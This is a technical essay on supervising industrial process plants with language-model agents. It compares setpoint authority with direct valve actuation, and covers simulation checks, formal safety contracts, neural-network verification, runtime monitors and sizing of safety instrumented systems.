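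Vyas and Mercangöz helped to develop the rules they tested, so independent evidence is useful. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) checked language models' proposals against piping diagrams and lists of forbidden actions. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the checks caught every invalid proposal in the categories they covered. But these rules do not predict how the plant will respond, so they can accept a temperature setpoint that the loop cannot reach because its cooling valve is already fully open.

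### Which faults the agents could handle

Eight of the 18 stops occurred in scenarios with a pump trip but no condenser or drum fault. Agents generally recovered from single pump trips by starting the standby pump, and the same command helped in scenarios that combined faults.

Conventional logic could probably do this too, by starting the standby pump whenever the main pump trips. The experiment has no such baseline, so it does not show that these recoveries need a language model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) itself advises against using a language model where a set of rules already covers the problem.

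Three more shutdowns came from slow faults in reactor pressure control: the restricted vent, the biased sensor, and both together. All three ended with too much liquid in the reboiler at the bottom of the column, far from the original fault. Agents could also cause problems in other parts of the plant. In one run with the restricted vent, an unchecked agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint, which upset the balance between reactor and column. The reflux drum ran low and shut down the plant after the vent had recovered. An action chosen by simulation kept the plant running.

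The remaining seven stops involved lost condenser cooling or a leaking reflux drum, and most combinations of model and check failed to prevent them. This probably explains why the number seven appears so often in the table.

The drum leak is hard to handle because the level loop can't fully offset it. Normally 153.2 kmol of condensed vapour enters the drum each hour, of which 80 returns to the column as reflux and 73.2 leaves as product. When the drum starts to leak 100 kmol per hour, the level loop can offset at most 73.2 of that by shutting off the product. The drum still loses a net 26.8 kmol per hour unless the reflux falls by about a third or the condenser condenses more vapour.

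One unchecked agent responded to the leak by lowering the drum's level setpoint. The loop then withdrew more product to reach the lower level, and the plant stopped at minute 23 instead of minute 46. The simulation check selected a lower feed rate and a higher temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The temperature loop reduced the reflux to reach its new setpoint, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended.

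More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In extra trials on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini more detail about the loops and the process. In several trials, both models still called for more reflux while the drum was draining.

### Why lost cooling was so hard

Vyas and Mercangöz also tested, without a language model, whether any single permitted action could keep the plant within its limits after each fault. In the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the pump starts, feed changes, auxiliary operations or column temperature setpoints they tried could do so.

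With the cooling-water valve fully open, the damaged condenser delivers about a third of its normal cooling. It can condense only about 50 kmol per hour, less than the 80 kmol per hour that normally returns to the column as reflux, so the drum empties. Cutting only the feed is slow to help because steam keeps boiling the liquid already in the column. If only the steam is reduced, feed keeps coming in and more unboiled liquid collects at the bottom.

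No single action was enough in any of the four scenarios, but three of them also include a reflux pump trip, which needs its own command. Only the scenario with the condenser fault alone tests whether one action can handle that fault. The analysis doesn't show whether a combination, such as less feed and less steam, would have worked. The agents could send up to three commands at once, but these scenarios remained among the hardest for them. An orderly shutdown may be the right response when cooling falls this far, even though the benchmark would count it as a failure.

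### A perfect copy and a stopped clock

The simulation used for checking had the same equations as the plant and started from its true state. It also included the active faults, so it could predict the effect of a biased sensor that the agent had misdiagnosed. A real plant's simulation would start from the biased reading and might leave out the fault.

Plant time was also paused while the model and the checks ran. After the reflux pump trips, the plant has about seven minutes before it stops. In a separate test, the monitor took up to two minutes to confirm the same fault, which can leave only about 290 seconds for a decision. With simulation checks, alone or combined with rules, Qwen3 and Mistral averaged 336 to 405 seconds per decision, so they would probably have acted too late on a running plant. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds without a check and 118 with simulation. Faster computers would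 shorten these times, but an unchecked decision in 8 seconds could still be better than a checked one that arrives after the plant has stopped.

Alhazmi avoided both simplifications in tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical plant simulation. The checking model was not given the true disturbance, and accepted actions took effect after a delay, about three minutes in one published example. Conventional regulatory loops kept the plant within its limits in 24 of 39 runs. With the language model Claude Sonnet 5 supervising at its higher reasoning setting, the plant stayed within limits in all 39.

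This is good evidence that a language model can supervise a plant when the checking model is imperfect and decisions take time. But Alhazmi used the benchmark's built-in disturbances and added no equipment faults, and an expert-designed conventional controller also succeeded in all 39 runs. A scripted table of rules stayed within limits as well as the language model did. In the 15 runs that the regulatory loops had failed, the language model named the cause correctly every time, while the table did so only twice. A correct diagnosis still helps the staff who must repair the equipment.

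### Language models that switch pumps and valves

An earlier study, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026), included an agent that operated equipment itself. The researchers tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on two simulated plants. They told each agent what the fault was and simulated its proposals before carrying them out.

The first plant fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth. The agent switched its pumps and on–off valves directly. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals of 60 and 51 out of 60 appear to include ten runs without a fault.)

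GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed pump or valve. But when the main pump was degraded, it often switched on both that pump and the bypass equipment, and 71 of its 184 activations in that scenario were unnecessary. When only a sensor had failed, it sometimes switched to the bypass unnecessarily. Feedback from the checks corrected fewer than half of the runs that went wrong under these two faults.

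In the second plant, a cooled reactor, the agent could change only the setpoints for temperature, level and feed flow. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The two models differed most when the cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten of those runs, usually after about two corrections, and GPT-4o-mini in four. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as failed if a conventional fallback had to take over, so a failure did not necessarily mean a shutdown.

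When fouling reduced the reactor's cooling, lowering the feed setpoint brought the temperature back under control. This worked because the reaction produces the heat, so less feed means less heat. In the acetone column, most of the heat that the condenser must remove comes from steam, so cutting the feed helps much less. Whether changing setpoints is enough after a loss of cooling therefore depends on the source of the heat.

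The higher success rates on the tank plant do not show that direct switching is better than changing setpoints, because the two plants involved different problems. Choosing a route through a few tanks is also much simpler than continuously adjusting a control valve.

### Would direct valve access have helped?

None of the *OperAItor* agents could move the control valves, so the benefit of direct access has to be inferred from how the plant works. A result from control theory narrows the possibilities. Osella, Haimovich and Seron (2013), in *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy*, describe a linear plant with failed actuators. It can hold a target $v_{\text{ref}}$ only if there are a constant state $\bar{x}$ and a constant input $\bar{u}$ that satisfy

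$$A\bar{x} + BF\bar{u} = 0, \qquad C_v\bar{x} = v_{\text{ref}}.$$

The matrix $F$ has a zero for each failed actuator, $A$ and $B$ describe the plant, and $C_v$ selects the variable that has the target. If no input from the remaining actuators can hold that variable at its target, no controller can do so, however sophisticated. The plant then needs a different target or different equipment, and a supervisory agent can often provide either.

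| Fault | What a supervisory agent can do | What direct valve access could add |
|---|---|---|
| Pump trip | Start the standby pump | Nothing, because no valve restores the pump's flow |
| Restricted outlet or vent | Reduce the feed; open the blowdown valve if the vent is restricted | Little, because the loop can already command the faulty valve to open fully |
| Heater stuck at full output | Start emergency cooling | Nothing at the heater, which ignores commands |
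| Pressure sensor reads low | Lower the pressure setpoint to 2.5 bar | A vent opening that does not depend on the faulty reading |
| Lost condenser cooling | Reduce the feed, lower the bottom-temperature setpoint to cut the steam, and raise the top-temperature setpoint to cut the reflux | A faster joint cut in steam, reflux and feed, but no extra cooling |
| Leaking reflux drum | Reduce the feed and raise the top-temperature setpoint | A faster cut in reflux |

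The sensor fault is the clearest case for direct access. To hold the true pressure at its normal 3.0 bar, the loop would need a setpoint of 1.8 bar, below the permitted range. An agent with access to the vent could return it to its normal opening, which should keep the pressure near 3.0 bar as long as hydrogen production stayed the same. But no loop would then correct the pressure if production changed. The agent would also first have to recognise the fault, which the diagnosis methods sometimes confused with a restricted vent. A plant could get much the same benefit by letting operators correct a confirmed sensor bias inside the loop.

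After a loss of cooling or a drum leak, direct access to the valves would mainly save time. An agent could reduce the steam and reflux at once, without waiting for the temperature loops to respond to new setpoints. This might matter when the condenser fault occurs alone, because the plant then has only 13 minutes before it stops. The same access would let a mistaken agent drain the drum faster than it could through the level loop. A safer option might be a prepared command that reduces feed, steam and reflux together by amounts that engineers have already tested. The agent could trigger this command without controlling each valve.

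## What must be formally specified in each architecture

*OperAItor* tested its agents in 20 situations, but others will arise in a real plant. A mathematical proof can cover every situation that satisfies its assumptions. Engineers must first specify those assumptions and the property they want to prove, and both depend on whether the AI system changes setpoints or moves valves.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

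*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme for such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model or calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the reactor in the acetone plant, the world model would include the heat balance, and the specification could be that the temperature stays below the trip at 348 K.

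Much of this is familiar to control engineers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing safety specifications is routine in automatic control, and that engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft controllers. A temperature limit is also much easier to define than the "harm" that a chatbot's advice might cause.

A specification needs a world model only if it concerns outcomes. A verifier can check "Never request a setpoint above 340 K" without a model of the reactor, because the rule concerns only the AI system's output, but checking "Never let the reactor exceed 348 K" requires one. If the AI system can only change setpoints, engineers can restrict its obligations to its output and prove the remaining requirements for the conventional control loop. If it controls the actuators directly, its obligations concern the plant's behavior, so verifying them requires a world model.

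Any guarantee about outcomes depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved over $n$ steps should hold with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The reactor's controller acts once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. Even if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability that the specification holds for a full year is only 59%. Raising it to 99% would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in 50 million, which would be very hard to establish for a plant whose catalyst ages. This is a strong reason to keep checking the model while the plant runs, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

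The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on this scheme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's toolkit was originally meant for controlling physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the toolkit would now also serve software, hardware and other areas. ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition for machine-learning research and moved the money to the toolkit.

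*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised plan, makes cybersecurity the initial focus for applications, and a funding call from ARIA (2026) follows that plan. Industrial process control appears only in a list of possible domains. Ammann mentions a design that would suit a plant, in which engineers certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. This is a Simplex architecture with a proof for the whole system. But the programme ends in late 2027, and its plan describes no application to a process plant so far.

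### A contract for setpoint authority

An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a component relies on and what it must deliver when they hold. Zheng and colleagues recommend such contracts for systems with learned components, with explicit assumptions about, for example, sensor quality, delays and operating conditions. Signal temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic, can express these contracts precisely. In this notation, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times from now on", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}$ means "at some moment within the next minute".

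Consider the acetone reactor's temperature loop. If $r$ is the setpoint in kelvin and $t$ the time in minutes, the AI system's obligation is

$$\varphi_{\text{AI}} = \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(325 \leq r \leq 340 \;\wedge\; |r(t) - r(t-1)| \leq 0.5\bigr).$$

The setpoint must stay within its permitted range and may move by at most 0.5 K in any minute. The assumptions about the loop are

$$\varphi_{\text{loop}} = \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{auto} \;\wedge\; |T_m - T| \leq 0.5 \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}(|v-u| \leq 0.02) \;\wedge\; d \in D\bigr).$$

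In words, the loop is in automatic, and the measured temperature $T_m$ is within 0.5 K of the true temperature $T$. The valve position $v$ comes within 2% of the command $u$ at least once a minute. The disturbances $d$ stay within a stated set $D$, which might allow the feed temperature to vary by 5 K in either direction. The engineers then have to prove that

$$\varphi_{\text{AI}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{loop}} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}\,(|T - r| \leq 5),$$

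provided that the loop starts at rest at its setpoint. Since $r$ never exceeds 340 K, the reactor then never exceeds 345 K, which is 3 K below the trip. The range and the trip come from the benchmark, while the other limits are illustrative.

The 5 K bound has to hold for every permitted sequence of setpoints, because a series of small moves can excite a poorly damped loop. For a linear loop, the worst case has a simple formula. If $g(\tau)$ is the error that remains $\tau$ minutes after a step of 1 K, a setpoint that moves by at most $\rho$ per minute causes an error of at most

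$$\rho \int_0^\infty |g(\tau)|\, d\tau.$$

In the published step test, this loop came within 20% of its new target after 10.5 minutes. If the error decays exponentially, its integral is about 6.5 minutes, so permitted setpoint changes cause an error of at most 0.5 × 6.5 ≈ 3.3 K. The sensor error adds 0.5 K, and the disturbances to feed temperature and steam pressure that Vyas and Mercangöz tested add about 0.5 K. The total of 4.3 K leaves a little room for overshoot. This is only an estimate. A proof would need the full response and a bound on how far the real loop departs from linear behavior.

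$\varphi_{\text{AI}}$ contains no plant variables. The range and rate limits in the local controller can enforce this specification whatever the AI system outputs, so no proof about the AI system itself is needed.

### A contract for direct actuation

If the AI system commands the heating valve, the proof needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the plant never leaves once inside. This set is closely related to the recoverable region of a Simplex backup.

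Suppose the engineers have shown that the reactor never warms faster than $5(v - 0.57)$ K per minute, even with the worst permitted disturbance. At full heating, where $v = 1$, this is 2.15 K per minute. The valve takes one minute to travel its full range, so closing it from position $v$ to 0.57 lets the reactor warm by up to a further $2.5(v-0.57)^2$ K. With a limit of 347 K, a suitable set is

$$S = \{(T,v) : T + 2.5\,\max(0,\, v-0.57)^2 \leq 347\}.$$

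From any state in $S$, closing the valve keeps the plant in $S$, so at least one safe command always exists. The AI system has to choose a safe command every time. If $h$ is the interval between decisions, its obligation is

$$\varphi_{\text{AI}} = \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{decision} \wedge (T,v) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,h]}\,(T,v) \in S\bigr).$$

Whenever the AI system decides and the plant is in $S$, the new command must keep the plant in $S$ until the next decision. If the plant starts in $S$, it therefore stays there, and the temperature never exceeds 347 K. The assumptions are

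$$\varphi_{\text{plant}} = \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(|T_m - T| \leq 0.5 \;\wedge\; \dot{v} = \operatorname{sgn}(u-v) \;\wedge\; \dot{T} \leq 5(v-0.57) \;\wedge\; \text{gap} \leq h\bigr).$$

The sensor assumption is the same as before. The other assumptions are that the valve moves towards its command at full speed, the bound on the heating rate is correct, and the gap between commands is never longer than $h$.

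The decision interval strongly affects which commands are safe. Suppose the valve is at its normal position of 0.61 and the AI system commands full heating. With a decision every minute, the reactor could warm by 1.8 K before the next decision and by 0.5 K more while the valve closed. Allowing for the sensor error, the command is safe up to a reading of about 344.2 K. With a decision every five minutes, it is safe only up to about 335.7 K. That is roughly the reactor's normal temperature, so the AI system could hardly ever use full heating.

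A proof for one interval does not carry over to another. Adhikary and Dey start from a linear plant model, $\dot{x} = \Phi x + \Gamma u$, and derive the version that a digital controller needs:

$$x_{k+1} = A_h x_k + B_h u_k, \qquad A_h = e^{\Phi h}, \qquad B_h = \int_0^h e^{\Phi t}\,\Gamma\, dt.$$

Both matrices depend on $h$, and switching between intervals can temporarily destabilise the plant, just as switching between backups can. An AI system that slows down when its computer is busy would therefore need a proof that covers the switching too.

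### The two contracts compared

| | Setpoint authority | Direct actuation |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | The plant, the valve and the PI controller's integral term | The plant, the valve and any memory the AI system keeps |
| Model accuracy | Must describe how the loop follows its setpoint; feedback corrects some errors | Must bound the plant's response to every possible valve command |
| Time scale | The loop's interval; a late setpoint does no harm to the proof | The AI system's own interval and delays |
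| Interactions | Other loops respond to changes in the controlled variable | The AI system may also combine valve movements that no loop would |
| After retraining the AI system | Nothing to prove again if the range and rate limits stay the same | The AI system's obligation, unless a monitor enforces it |
| After retuning the loop | The whole proof for the loop | Nothing, unless the loop is the backup |

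The number of state variables depends on how much of the plant the proof includes. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the reactor with four: the amounts of liquid, acetone and hydrogen, and the internal energy. Adding the valve position and the integral term makes six. The whole plant has 41, or 49 with the integral terms of its eight loops, not counting valves. The direct-actuation example needs only two because it replaces the chemistry with a bound on the heating rate. This bound is conservative because the real reaction absorbs more heat as the reactor warms, so the temperature would rise less than the bound allows.

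Neither contract covers the reactor's pressure. A hotter reactor makes hydrogen faster, and the pressure loop takes 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change, about three times as long as the temperature loop. The pressure therefore needs its own contract, which would assume that the temperature changes slowly. The temperature contract assumes limited disturbances from the pressure loop. Because each contract depends on the other, the proof has to move forward in time and show that if both have held until now, both will hold for the next interval. This applies to either arrangement, but with direct actuation the AI system could heat the reactor and close the hydrogen vent at the same time.

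### How to verify a neural controller

If no monitor enforces the direct-actuation obligation, engineers have to prove that the AI system itself, usually a neural network, meets it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists several methods, including logical solvers, integer programming and reachability analysis. Reachability analysis starts from a set of plant states, such as all temperatures from 335 to 337 K. It calculates the range of commands that the network could send from those states, then the range of states that the plant could reach under those commands. It repeats these steps until the end of a chosen period. If the calculated states never include an unsafe one, no run that begins in the starting set can reach an unsafe state during that period.

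The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. Suppose two neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and the network adds them. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives 0 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. Each control step widens the calculated range further, and eventually it may include unsafe states that the plant could never reach.

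Better tools keep track of how the neurons' outputs depend on one another. They also divide the starting set into smaller pieces and verify each one separately. Halving every variable's range gives 16 pieces with four variables, but about two trillion with the acetone plant's 41 variables.

### What the tools can verify in 2026

Two annual competitions show the size of the problems on which current tools are tested. In one, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) tested four tools on neural networks that control a simulated system. The 12 test problems involve cars, aircraft, spacecraft, robots and other mechanical systems, but no process plant. None of the problems has more than 12 state variables, and no network has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons.

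The periods covered are short, at most 40 seconds. For a slow plant, the number of control steps is a better measure. A drone problem covers five seconds in 50 steps, and the same number of steps would cover 50 minutes in a reactor with one decision a minute. Some faults in the acetone plant take longer than that, about three hours, to cause a shutdown.

One tool verified those five seconds of flight in 33 seconds. Another divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, and a third could not verify the full set. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables. In one attempt, simulated runs stayed stable, but the calculated range grew too wide to be useful.

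How engineers train a network also affects how easily they can verify it. In a navigation problem, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a network trained on single points but 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states. The result can also depend on how the tool models the controller's timing. A pendulum controller passed when it held each command for 0.05 seconds, as its specification required, but failed when the tool modelled it as acting continuously.

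The other competition tests networks in isolation, without repeated interaction with a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far more than a valve controller needs. But the properties tested on it concern changes to particular images, whereas a safety proof for a controller has to hold everywhere in the operating range. One set of problems does require proofs over a whole range, including a check that the system never leaves its safe set, but its control tasks have only two to six state variables. The isolated reactor loop has six, and the whole plant has far more.

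The verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the tool in fourth place made 94. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Ammann favours a similar approach called neural certificates, in which AI finds a function, such as a Lyapunov function, and a small trusted program checks it.

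Invariant sets avoid the problem of growing ranges because the proof only has to cover one decision interval from every state in the set. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, notes that tools that follow a controller and plant step by step can only cover a limited time. It describes earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance that first proved a set of rules safe for unlimited time, then checked whether a neural network always obeyed them.

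This approach would suit a reactor. Engineers could work out the highest safe heating command for each combination of temperature and valve position, and prove once that any controller that stays within these limits keeps the plant in $S$. After retraining, they would only have to check that the new network stays within the limits, without analysing the reactor again. A network that takes many other measurements as input would still be harder to check than one that takes only temperature and valve position.

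The language models that have supervised simulated plants have billions of parameters, so none of this is realistic for them. Zheng and colleagues advise against treating such models as the trusted core of a system and recommend checking their outputs independently.

### Does setpoint authority make the proof easy?

Keeping the AI system out of the proof is an advantage, but engineers still have to prove that the regulatory loop meets its side of the contract. Plants seldom have a formal model of their regulatory loops. An engineer typically tunes a loop with a few step tests and adjusts it if it oscillates, so a loop can work for 20 years without anyone writing down which disturbances it can handle.

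The PI law is short but hard to analyse because its deadband, output limits and windup protection make the loop follow different equations in different conditions. A linear proof covers only one set of equations. If a large disturbance drives the heating valve fully open, the 5 K bound may fail even though every setpoint was acceptable. The set $D$ has to exclude such disturbances, and someone has to show that the plant will not produce them.

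Retuning the loop invalidates the proof. Maintenance staff may change a gain to stop a valve from wearing out, and they would have no reason to think of a proof about the AI system. The change could make the reactor follow its setpoint more slowly. If the integral in the earlier estimate grew from 6.5 to 10 minutes, permitted setpoint changes alone could cause an error of 5 K, the entire allowance.

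Switching the loop to manual also breaks the contract, because the loop no longer follows the setpoint. Unless the setpoint tracks the measurement in manual, the error may already exceed 5 K when the loop returns to automatic, and the contract must then exclude a recovery period.

The loop's proof also does not cover variables that have no control loop, such as the compressor temperatures on the gas platform that Torraca Neto and colleagues simulated. A proof that each pressure followed its setpoint would have been correct but would not have prevented the compressors from overheating.

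For a single limit, the proof for direct actuation may be simpler. The example above needed a bound on the heating rate and the valve's closing time, but no PI gains. Engineers could get these two values from equipment data and a cautious heat balance. The hard part is ensuring that every command from a complicated AI system keeps the plant within the invariant set, and a monitor can do that while the plant runs.

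The stronger argument for setpoint authority is that engineers can retrain or replace the AI system without revisiting their proof of the loop's half of the contract. They need to revisit the proof only when the loop or the plant changes, which probably happens less often than AI developers release new models.

### What a runtime monitor can take over

A monitor can enforce some parts of the contracts and check others while the plant runs.

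| Obligation or assumption | What a monitor can do | What remains to be shown in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint range and rate | Limit each request | That the limiter works correctly |
| Loop in automatic with approved gains | Read the mode and gains, and block the AI system if they change | That the loop is safe with those gains |
| Sensor error | Compare independent sensors | That the sensors do not share a fault |
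| Valve response | Compare the valve's position with its command | That the plant stays safe until the monitor detects a stuck valve |
| Heating rate and disturbances | Compare predicted and measured temperatures | That the safety margin covers the time needed to detect an error |
| Every valve command keeps the plant in $S$ | Predict the effect of each command and replace unsafe ones | That the backup keeps the plant in $S$ |

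With the last of these checks in place, the neural network needs no safety proof under direct actuation either, which removes the part of the contract that current tools handle worst. Testing the network is still worthwhile, because one that often outputs unsafe commands will repeatedly trigger a switch to the backup.

Zheng and colleagues suggest generating monitors from the verified properties, so that the proof and the running system use the same definitions. They also want components to report an "unknown" or degraded state when an assumption fails. For a setpoint contract, this could mean the AI system loses write access as soon as someone changes a gain and regains it when an engineer has approved the new tuning.

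But a monitor needs time to detect a wrong assumption. Suppose the heating medium is hotter than the contract allows, so the reactor keeps warming by 0.2 K per minute with the valve at 0.57, where the model predicts no warming. Each reading may be wrong by 0.5 K in either direction, so the monitor can't rule out sensor error until the readings have risen by more than 1 K. This takes five minutes if the sensor's error stays constant, and up to ten if it changes unfavourably. If the reactor started at the 347 K limit, it would reach the trip at 348 K in five minutes, before the monitor could detect the fault in the model.

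A backup that closes the valve completely near the limit, instead of stopping at 0.57, would probably prevent the trip without waiting for the diagnosis. It would cool the reactor more than necessary and lose some production, but its safety would depend much less on the exact heating rate.

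## What the independent safety system must catch

A monitor inside the control system can fail together with that system, so a hazardous plant also needs an independent safety instrumented system (SIS). An AI controller can change how often the SIS must act and how fast the plant approaches a limit.

### Sizing a safety function

A safety function can be broken without anyone noticing. A shut-off valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and nobody finds out until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Engineers therefore rate a function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it does not work when a demand comes. If nothing else protects the plant, hazardous events occur with the frequency

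$$h = d \times \text{PFD},$$

where $d$ is the number of demands per year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes using the same quantities in reverse, to find the required PFD from the demand rate and the tolerable hazard rate.

Suppose a company accepts one vessel rupture in 10,000 years, so $h$ is 0.0001 per year. The safety function needs a PFD of 0.001 if there is one demand every ten years, or 0.0001 if there is one every year. If an AI controller raised the demand rate from one every ten years to one every year, the unchanged safety function's PFD would be ten times too high.

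IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003) reproduces its first edition, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces hazardous events |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
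| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tenfold rise in demands therefore moves the requirement from the strictest end of SIL 2 to the strictest end of SIL 3. The accompanying guidance, *IS/IEC 61511-2* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), includes two designs that illustrate the hardware involved. The simpler one has a single switch, relay logic and one final element, such as a valve, and its PFD is 0.0077. The more elaborate one has three transmitters and three logic channels that vote two out of three, plus two final elements, either of which is enough, and its PFD is about 0.0003. With one demand in ten years, the simpler design allows a rupture every 1,300 years and the elaborate one every 33,000. With one demand a year, even the elaborate design allows a rupture every 3,300 years, which misses the target.

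A plant could install both designs side by side. Together they would easily meet the target on paper, but the guidance warns that shared causes of failure, such as freezing air lines or a mistake in a common specification, reduce the benefit. According to Kenexis' *When All You Eggs Are BPCS and SIS Protection Layers*, the standard's 2016 edition singles out cases where risk must be reduced by a factor of 10,000 or more, regardless of which layers provide the reduction. The example with one demand a year needs that much reduction.

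### How much the control system may count for

In these calculations, the standard does not let engineers assume that failures of the basic process control system (BPCS) start the chain of events less often than $10^{-5}$ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to once in ten years. Ed Marszal of Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, considers the figure pessimistic for most control loops, but it also allows for human error, such as leaving a loop in manual. A company that claims a lower failure rate has to design and run the loop as a safety system.

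The limit sets the lowest failure rate a study may assume, but it is not evidence that an AI system achieves that rate. If demands arrive at random at an average rate of $d$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-dT}$. A plant would therefore need about 30 years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that its AI system causes fewer than one in ten years. Even if the AI system at Yokkaichi caused no demands in its four years of service, that record would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. Similar plants could pool their experience if they ran the same model under similar conditions.

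The BPCS can also help stop a dangerous event that has already begun. The 2003 edition allowed engineers to claim a risk reduction of less than 10 for this, and the 2016 edition allows up to 10. In another Kenexis podcast, Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, in which a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The safety function cuts off the fuel, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive. Some plants therefore delay the cutoff and first let the BPCS turn the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes without a shutdown.

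In one chain of events, engineers may count at most two protective layers that depend on the BPCS, or only one if a BPCS failure starts the chain. If the heater's flow loop fails, they may count either the automatic reduction of the flame or the operator's response to an alarm, but not both. They probably cannot count even the reduction, because it relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop. A fault tree, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an event, supports the rule. Marszal found that two layers that share only the control computer can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not by a factor of 1,000, because they share that computer.

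### When demands become frequent

The standard treats more than one demand a year as frequent. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the same boundary in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, and Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) confirms it for process plants. Above that boundary, multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) overstates the accident rate, because a broken safety function can miss only one demand before the resulting accident reveals the fault.

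Let $\lambda$ be the frequency with which the safety function fails unnoticed, and $T$ the time between tests. If a fault lasts until the next test or the next demand, the hazard rate is

$$h = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-dT}}{dT}\right).$$

A safety function that fails once in 500 years and is tested annually has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. With one demand in ten years, the formula gives a hazardous event every 10,000 years, as before. With one demand a year, it gives one every 1,400 years. With ten a year, it gives one every 560 years, whereas simply multiplying the PFD by the demand rate would give one every 100 years. Accidents cannot become more frequent than failures of the safety function, however many demands arrive, as Analog Devices' *Hazardous Event Rate* also points out.

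Marszal argues in a third Kenexis podcast that the boundary of one demand a year is a simplification, because the distinction depends on whether a test or a demand is likely to find the fault first. In the case with ten demands a year, monthly tests would lengthen the interval from 560 to about 1,600 years, still far short of 10,000. More testing therefore cannot fully compensate for an AI system that keeps triggering the safety function.

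### How each placement produces demands

When a control loop works, a wrong setpoint alone rarely causes a demand on the safety system, as the acetone plant illustrates. The table combines the setpoint ranges, overshoots and trip points that Vyas and Mercangöz published, on the assumption that overshoot grows in proportion to the setpoint step.

| Variable | Permitted setpoints | Peak after a step across the whole range | High trip |
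|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 325 to 340 K | 340.9 K | 348 K |
| Reactor pressure | 2.5 to 3.4 bar | 3.4 bar | 4.0 bar |
| Liquid in reactor | 40 to 60 kmol | 60.8 kmol | 72 kmol |
| Column pressure | 0.90 to 1.12 bar | 1.16 bar | 1.35 bar |
| Liquid in reflux drum | 16 to 40 kmol | 41.9 kmol | 45.4 kmol |
| Liquid in reboiler | 18 to 46 kmol | 48.0 kmol | 51.8 kmol |

None of these steps reaches a trip. The AI system could cause one only in combination with another fault, such as a stuck valve or a biased sensor, or through interactions between loops. The existing hazard study should already include both faults. When the AI system changes setpoints, the main new danger is to variables without their own control loop, such as the compressor temperatures on the gas platform simulated by Torraca Neto and colleagues. If those temperatures had trips, a supervisor that tracked pressure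 well could still trigger them.

Under direct actuation, a single wrong command can take the reactor to its trip temperature. In the illustrative heating model used earlier for the direct-actuation proof, full heating warms the reactor by up to 2.15 K per minute, so it can go from its normal 335.74 K to the trip in 5.7 minutes. A control loop with a setpoint of 340 K would have reduced the heating long before that.

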